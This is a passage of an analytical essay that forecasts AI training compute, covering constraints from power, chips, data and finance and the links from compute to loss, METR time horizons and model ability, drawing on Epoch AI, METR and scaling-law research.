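Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce its power needs. Chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030, using 8-bit numbers would double that, and runs three times as long would spread the energy over more days. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

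It then estimated how much power one company could get in the United States:

1. Data center capacity grows 15 percent a year, from about 40 gigawatts in 2024 to 90 in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI take 60 gigawatts, which leaves 30 for AI.
3. The largest AI company has a third of that and puts 80 percent of its share into one training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts.

Capacity has since grown faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI itself forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If each company had 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, their combined 24 would be most of what Epoch AI had expected for all AI in the country in 2030. These are still targets, and some of the capacity may be abroad.

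The 80 percent in the last step looks too high. OpenAI used about half its computing for inference in 2025, and final training runs took a tenth of its research spending in 2024. The right figure is hard to determine, because a run can occupy a large part of a company's chips for a few months and still be a small part of its annual spending. But even at 25 percent, the largest company would have about 2.5 gigawatts for one run, enough for 8×10^28 FLOP at the efficiency Epoch AI expected for 2030.

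A single site may be enough. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so the site could complete 5×10^28 FLOP in 11 months using 16-bit numbers, or about half that time using 8-bit ones. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion would need about eight months for the same computation at a third of peak 8-bit speed, or 17 months at 15 percent of peak.

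### Chips and memory

In 2024 Epoch AI expected annual production of AI processors to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. It expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, to limit that growth. Epoch AI assumed that each year's new processors would be 44 percent faster than the previous year's, so the computing power sold would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5× a year, which is in the upper half of that range.

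Its central estimate was that one run could use 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, or 26 percent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 385 million. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5× a year, it would pass 385 million in early 2029.

A training run of 5×10^28 FLOP would need about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the almost 20 million needed for 2×10^29 FLOP by Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it keeps quadrupling its computing power each year, the run would occupy about 70 percent of its chips at the end of 2026 and less than a fifth a year later.

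Memory could slow this growth. It is already scarce in 2026, and Counterpoint expects total production capacity to grow only about 22 percent a year until 2028. If AI chips keep the same amount of memory per unit of computing power, their share of the world's memory production would have to double every year, from 10 percent to 80 percent in three years, for example. Chip designers can give each processor less memory, but that hurts inference more than training.

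### Data and latency

Training takes about six FLOP for each weight and each token of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Epoch AI assumed that training works best with about 20 tokens per weight. A run of 5×10^28 FLOP would then train a model with 20 trillion weights on about 410 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had around 15 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed, which would be just enough.

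The margin is small. Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 tokens per weight, and at that ratio the run would need some 580 trillion tokens. Estimates of the web's size range from 100 trillion tokens for existing collections to 3,000 trillion if private data is included. Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion, though nobody knows how much they help a model reason. Developers can also train on the same text several times.

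Models can write training data themselves, which works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI guessed that generating enough good text for a run would take about as much computing as the run itself. If so, a data shortage would halve the size of the largest useful run instead of stopping growth. Developers have since moved toward training models on data the models generate. Epoch AI found that for GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. During much of that stage, the model practices on tasks and learns from its own attempts.

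Latency is a much more distant limit. Developers train on text in batches and have to finish each one before starting the next. With 60 million tokens per batch, a size rumored for GPT-4, the 410 trillion tokens make about 6.8 million batches. In a nine-month run, each batch can take 3.5 seconds. Epoch AI put unavoidable delays at up to about 440 microseconds per layer, so there would be time for almost 8,000 layers. Current large models have around a hundred. Exchanging results around an 11,000-kilometer loop of US data centers would add only about 0.1 seconds per batch.

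### Money

A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the figure as high as $50 billion. If a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs 6 gigawatts in 2030, a run of 5×10^28 FLOP would need 1.5 gigawatts that year, or about 2.5 gigawatts in 2028, when chips will be less efficient. The 2028 site would cost roughly $95 billion to $125 billion, and the developer could use it for other work for years after the run.

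The five largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) could pay for several such sites a year. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But Epoch AI found that the companies' spending was growing about 70 percent a year while the cash from their operations grew 23 percent. On these trends, their combined spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already had, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

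Crossing it does not force a company to stop. All five remain profitable, because they pay for equipment at once but count the cost against profits over several years. But they need outside money, and FactSet (2026) described a shift toward debt, share sales and leasing. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test of whether lenders would pay for much larger projects. Anthropic announced a $50 billion program when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and investors have since supplied nearly that much in debt:

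- They committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying.
- They lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, with Google covering part of the risk.

Investors charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the chip debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on the part it does not. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Good evidence supports that conclusion for the next year or two, but most of the lending depended on support from suppliers that profit from the sale. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, Broadcom and Google would lose business just as they had to cover the debts.

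The Information, by contrast, wrote that capital rather than computing has become the main bottleneck. It made this claim when introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, which probably find it harder to borrow than a developer backed by Google and Broadcom.

### Construction time

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. Most of the sites that will operate at the end of 2028 must therefore be under construction by late 2026, so forecasters can count them. For the same reason, a sudden rise in demand in 2027 would add little supply before 2029.

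Connecting a site to the grid can take longer. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that new US power plants waited an average of five years for a connection, transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. Construction time is therefore a weaker limit over five years than over two.

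### The useful length of a training run

The growth that comes from longer training runs will probably end soon. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to:

T ÷ g^T

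This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln(g). Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3× a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year. Multiplying these gives a g of about 4.05, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

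If growth in training compute then slowed from 5× to 3.6× a year, the 5×10^28 FLOP training run would come only about three months later, in late August 2028. Developers could also make up the difference by using more chips.

The limit on the length of training runs could fall. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), faster progress in algorithms makes long runs less worthwhile. If algorithms improved 6× a year instead of 3×, the best length would fall to under six months.

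### A larger share of the world's chips

The leading developers can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while, because other companies use most of the chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 15 to 20 percent. Even with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and many other uses.

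In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's stock of computing power. Their computing power grows 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent after five. The world's stock grew only 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. If it kept growing at that rate, they would reach 80 percent in just over three years.

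Raising their share of the world's computing from 20 to 80 percent would give these companies a one-time fourfold increase, equal to about a year and a half of growth in the world's stock. Their computing could then grow a hundredfold in 3.4 years instead of 4.8. They could not repeat this for the next hundredfold increase, because their share cannot exceed 100 percent.

After that, they could keep growing 4× a year only if the whole industry did. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49× a year, so spending would have to rise 2.7× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach more than $7 trillion in 2029, or about 7 percent of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the developers' growth has to slow toward the growth rate of total supply, which would probably slow the growth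 of time horizons too.

### Demand for tokens

Companies will keep paying for this expansion only if customers want what it produces. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4×. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9× a year.

The demand figure comes from the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. Both grew about tenfold in a year. Both count tokens that companies served, so supply must have kept up. If hardware capacity grew only 3.4×, the rest came from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle or doing other work. The counts also mix search summaries that take little compute with long programming tasks, and prices changed during the period.

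Whether there is a shortage depends heavily on the length of the requests. Exponential View's total for demand is about 5 billion tokens per second. If users send eight tokens for each one they receive, about 560 million of those are output tokens. With 8,000-token prompts, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens per second, so demand would take more than three years to reach their capacity.

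With 128,000-token prompts, the same chips could generate only 500 million tokens per second, so there may already be a shortage. Epoch AI calculated that software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The upper figure is a generous guess because it relies on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which is a maximum rather than an average.

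Some signs of scarcity are ambiguous. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes usage limits and chatbots that send easy questions to smaller models. A company that charges $20 a month for heavy use would need such measures even with plenty of chips. Rental prices are better evidence, because they show what buyers will pay. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.

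### Two paths to 2030

The total supply of chips depends mostly on spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies spending $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 through 2030. The table compares that path with one where chip sales, measured in computing power, keep growing 2.5× a year. It assumes that chips take a constant share of spending, that performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, and that nobody retires old chips.

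| World stock of AI chips (H100-equivalents) | Sales grow 2.5× a year | Spending levels off |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| End of 2027 | 136 million | 135 million |
| End of 2028 | 344 million | 262 million |
| End of 2030 | 2,160 million | 717 million |
| Growth over the five years | 108× | 36× |
| Date of a hundredfold increase | late 2030 | early 2033 |

Rising revenue and the record of past forecasts support the case for continued growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and Broadcom and its partners have designed their lending program to support over 20 gigawatts through 2028. Analysts raised their forecast for 2026 by half in six months, so a flat forecast after 2027 may reflect caution more than evidence that growth will stop.

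But for sales to grow 2.5× a year, spending would have to rise about 1.7× a year, to more than $5 trillion in 2030. The cloud companies can't pay for that from their current cash flow, and lenders have so far financed only tens of billions at a time. Growth between the two paths seems more likely than either.

The paths hardly differ before 2028, so on either one a training run of 5×10^28 FLOP that year would need about 2 percent of the world's chips at the end of 2028. A run of 5×10^29 FLOP by 2030 would be much harder. It would take about 15 gigawatts of power and $570 billion to $750 billion for a site or several linked ones. At 20 tokens per weight, it would also need about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than twice the text on the indexed web.

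## Converting training compute into a forecast of ability

Forecasters usually start by estimating how far a hundredfold increase in training compute will lower a model's prediction error. They then add an allowance for better algorithms and estimate what the result means for the tasks the model can do. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Hundreds of controlled experiments support the estimates of prediction error, but the link to tasks depends on a few dozen models and some disputed assumptions.

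### From training compute to prediction error

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it did not see in training. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and researchers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted this formula to the results:

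L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and the limited training text.

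The same team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^23 FLOP. With 100 times as much computing, a developer could make both numbers ten times as large:

| | Chinchilla | 100× the compute | 10,000× the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
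| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Error from limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.12, or about 6 percent. No amount of compute can lower the floor, so the more useful measure is the loss above it, which halves from 0.247 to 0.124. Each further hundredfold increase roughly halves it again, and so lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before.

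The published coefficients were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow and would have required more than 600,000 experiments. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, a reduction about 30 percent smaller than with the original coefficients.

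The correction makes a bigger difference to how a developer should divide computing between model size and training text. For a run of Chinchilla's size, the original coefficients give the lowest loss at about 90 tokens per weight, and the corrected ones at about 18. Chinchilla itself used 20. An older formula, from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, leads to far larger models. Under that formula, a developer with a hundred times the computing would use about 29 times the weights and only 3.5 times the text.

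### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is a logarithm averaged over every token, so small differences add up over a long text. If loss falls by 0.12, the model assigns the right token a probability about 13 percent higher on average. These gains multiply over a passage of 100 tokens, so the probability assigned to the actual passage becomes about 200,000 times as high as before.

The average loss also doesn't show which predictions improved. Even a weak model can predict most tokens, such as the end of a common phrase. Suppose that one token in 100 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a better model raises its probability of getting that token right from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only ln(9) ÷ 100, or about 0.022, even though the model has gone from usually failing at that step to usually succeeding.

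Models with similar predicted losses can still differ noticeably in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much training compute as Chinchilla, but it had four times as many weights and was trained on much less text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

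A given loss does not correspond to a fixed exam score. A score on a multiple-choice test depends both on the probability the model assigns to the right answer and on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. A forecaster can therefore predict a larger model's loss quite well and still not know which tests it will pass.

### Adding algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated the gain from better algorithms at about 2.8× a year, with a wide 95 percent interval of 1.8× to 5.3×. This estimate is the main basis for the "about 3×" that forecasters often use.

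This uncertainty compounds over time. At 5× a year, training compute takes 2.9 years to grow a hundredfold. Over the same period, algorithms that improve 2.8× a year add another factor of 19, so effective compute grows about 1,900×. At the low and high ends of the interval for algorithmic improvement, it grows about 550× and 12,000×.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) disputed that efficiency improves at the same rate for all models. The earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed others, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Including that effect at large scale, they could explain a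 6,930-fold gain, or about 2.2× a year. A forecaster who applies the usual 3× a year to a small model will probably overestimate its progress.

Other evidence suggests faster progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated about 3.5× a year by comparing models' success on tasks instead of their loss. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. If the best of these Claude models are at least as able as Grok 4, Anthropic needed less than a fifth of the computing about a year later. The comparison is loose because it also reflects how efficient each company was to begin with.

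The disclosure also weakens any forecast that relies on training compute alone, because a leading developer evidently kept improving its models without following the trend of 5× growth a year.

### The Whitfill model of time horizons

The last step, from error to tasks, usually relies on the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, giving the same tasks to models and fitting a curve to each model's success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (about 3.3× a year).

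Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to this trend if computing grew more slowly. Their model makes two main assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and C is training compute.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, so progress depends on the computing available for experiments, E. In symbols, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−b) × E^k, where b and k are positive constants.

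The constant b represents how ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of algorithms is proportional to E^k ÷ A^b. Progress speeds up if E^k grows faster than A^b and slows down if it grows more slowly, until the two grow at the same rate. In the long run, the growth rate of A is therefore k/b times that of E. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so 5× a year is ln 5, or 1.61.) With computing growing as fast as it has, the adjustment takes only months.

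The rest follows in three steps:

1. The growth rate of effective compute is that of C plus that of A.
2. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research computing, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Effective compute then grows at (1 + k/b) × g.
3. The time horizon grows at s times this rate, where s is the percentage gain in time horizon from a 1 percent increase in effective compute:

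growth of time horizon = s × (1 + k/b) × g

Both the time horizon and research computing grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so s must have been steady too. As long as s stays steady, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

For OpenAI, the company with the most data, research computing and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in one went with roughly a hundredfold increase in the other. Training a single model with 100 times the computing would give a smaller gain. If algorithms improved 3.5× a year while computing and time horizons each grew about 3.3×, s is about 0.5, and a training run 100 times as large, with no change in algorithms, would extend the time horizon only about tenfold. The other factor of ten comes from better algorithms, which in this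 model require a hundredfold increase in computing for experiments.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If s is constant, a family of models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and every family's line should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

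They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The points leveled off somewhat at the top, which could mean that extra computing was starting to help less. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, so the small ones received far more text per weight than the largest. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least computing that could have reached each model's loss. Replacing the actual computing with this figure raised the R² to 0.949.

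The fit is good, but it rests on only two families, and some leveling off remained. A straight line would also be consistent with any other theory in which s is constant, so the test cannot show that experiments drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive either.

OpenAI forecasts that its spending on computing will grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then slow. Under that forecast, the model predicts that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month (about 167 working hours) at a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent, the same milestone is delayed by seven years, because systems reach that reliability later and more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

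### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons have since grown much faster than this model would predict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing 10× a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. If growth continues at 10× a year, a hundredfold increase in time horizons takes two years instead of nearly four, and the one-month time horizon arrives in about September 2027. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, models would reach one month in mid-2028. This would be delayed until 2033 only if time horizons doubled about every 28 months from now on.

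Faster growth in computing does not explain the difference. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.1× a year in the two years to the end of 2025. If time horizons grew at the same rate, as they roughly did in the past, they would double every 5.9 months. For the model to explain a doubling time of 3.6 months, research computing would have to grow about 10× a year.

The model treats computing power for experiments as the only limit on algorithmic progress, which is the assumption most likely to have failed. It leaves out researchers' labor and also rules out an explosion in AI ability driven by software alone. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that adding labor changes nothing if it grows as fast as computing power. But once AI agents do part of the research, effective labor can grow much faster than computing power. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential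 RSI in 2027*, METR studied this at Anthropic and found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration.

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It produced the first reasoning models in late 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of ability began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40 percent faster that October. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models.

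In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist used this to question METR's explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, but each sped up this way only once. Anthropic's acceleration may have come later because it started large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough. If nostalgebraist is right, progress may continue at the faster rate without accelerating further, whereas METR's explanation implies that each improvement in the models should help produce the next one sooner.

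A doubling time based on a few recent models can also mislead. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists METR's figures of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling every 3.4 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Using the ends of that interval gives doubling times of 4.8 and 2.1 months.

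The doubling time, estimated across many models, is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope, and at current rates it would shift the date of a milestone by a little over four months.

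Real work is a harder test than METR's tasks. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that those tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* instead tested the company's agents on its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through these figures puts the 50 percent time horizon at just under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months.

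On OpenAI's own work, the time horizon was less than a tenth of METR's highest figure, though it was still growing quickly. The growth rate also depends on the reliability required. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at 80 percent success, the time horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. A company that needs dependable results should therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline doubling time implies.

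### OpenAI's loss data

Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 can be used to check the first step, from computing to loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has learned from text but not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The test set is OpenAI's internal code, which the company knows is not public, according to staff remarks transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

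Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Any speed-up is surprising, because in a formula like Chinchilla's, steady growth in effective compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly as it approaches the floor.

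OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a simpler version of this, in which OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the training of its base models, then solved the problem in early 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing at once. This would explain both the flat period and the sudden fall after it.

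The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months. If the acceleration was mostly catching up, the average since GPT-4 of a little over 0.04 a year is a better guide, and the same drop would take about a year and a half. At the rate before 2026, it would take nearly three years.

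There are also doubts about the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. The test set is also small. But a change in 2024 would not produce a break in 2026, and Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same test set with the same division into tokens.

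A more basic problem is that nobody knows the floor for this test set. Suppose that, as with Chinchilla, each hundredfold increase in effective compute halves the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.4, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took about 10 times the effective compute. If it is 0.6, the fall took about 80 times, and if it is 0.7, about 4,000 times. The published losses are therefore not enough to work out how much effective compute OpenAI gained, or how much more a further fall would need.

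### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training. But it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Faisal and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* give his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

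| Model | Loss of base model | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, which is about a year and a half of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores lower than o1 or o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but does not limit how much more it can learn afterwards.

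Pachocki partly anticipates this in his article, acknowledging that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about whether loss should be used to limit AI development. Pachocki proposed the same limits for all developers, and Kaplan replied that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning.

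The main difficulty in forecasting ability from loss is that each has improved without a matching improvement in the other. From 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's loss hardly moved, while METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but neither Epoch AI's nor METR's index of ability shows a matching break in trend.

Three METR researchers have suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a preliminary hypothesis. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Benchmarks let a model write as much as it needs, so scores depend on both abilities. OpenAI may have mainly improved the use of many tokens in 2024 and 2025 and single-token prediction in 2026, while total progress stayed fairly steady. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers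 devised it after seeing the data. A better test would be whether future models with the same loss differ in ability by as much as GPT-4o and o3 did.

Until then, loss is a reasonable way to compare base models from the same developer but a poor way to compare finished models. A forecast that used compute to predict loss, and loss to predict ability, without allowing for reinforcement learning would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

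### Four forecasts from the same hundredfold increase

Suppose a forecaster starts from METR's highest figure in November 2026, 27 hours, and wants to know the time horizon after a hundredfold increase in training compute. At 5× a year, the increase takes 2.9 years. The answer depends on what else improves in that time:

| Assumption | Growth in time horizon | Resulting time horizon |
|---|---|---|
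| Only training compute grows, and algorithms stay the same | 10× | 270 hours (7 weeks of work) |
| Time horizons double every 7 months | 30× | 810 hours (5 months) |
| All research computing grows 100×, in the Whitfill model | 100× | 2,700 hours (16 months) |
| Time horizons double every 3.6 months | 740× | 20,000 hours (10 years) |

The top row shows the effect of extra computing alone. It is the right choice for comparing two models that a developer trains at about the same time with the same methods. It is too low as a forecast for 2029, because algorithms will almost certainly improve.

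The bottom row holds only if the fastest rate so far continues through almost ten more doublings. Growth in computing could slow well before then, because the largest developers' computing cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long. If growth in OpenAI's computing slowed from 4.1× a year to 2.6×, the rate for the world's stock, and growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, time horizons would double every 5.3 months instead of every 3.6. Over 2.9 years, they would grow about 90×, close to the Whitfill row. AI could push the figure back up by speeding up research.

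Growth in time horizon of roughly 30× to 100× seems a reasonable central forecast for well-defined software tasks that a computer can score, with a substantial chance of more. For OpenAI's own research tasks, where the time horizon was a little over two hours in October 2026, the same growth would extend it to about two to six weeks.

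## Estimating what more computing per problem buys

Spending 100 times as much computing on one problem can raise the chance of solving it from 1 percent to 63 percent, or barely change it. The result depends mostly on whether the attempts really differ and whether anyone can recognize a correct answer. *Test-time compute*, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, is the extra computing that a finished model uses to answer a particular question. There are four main ways to spend it:

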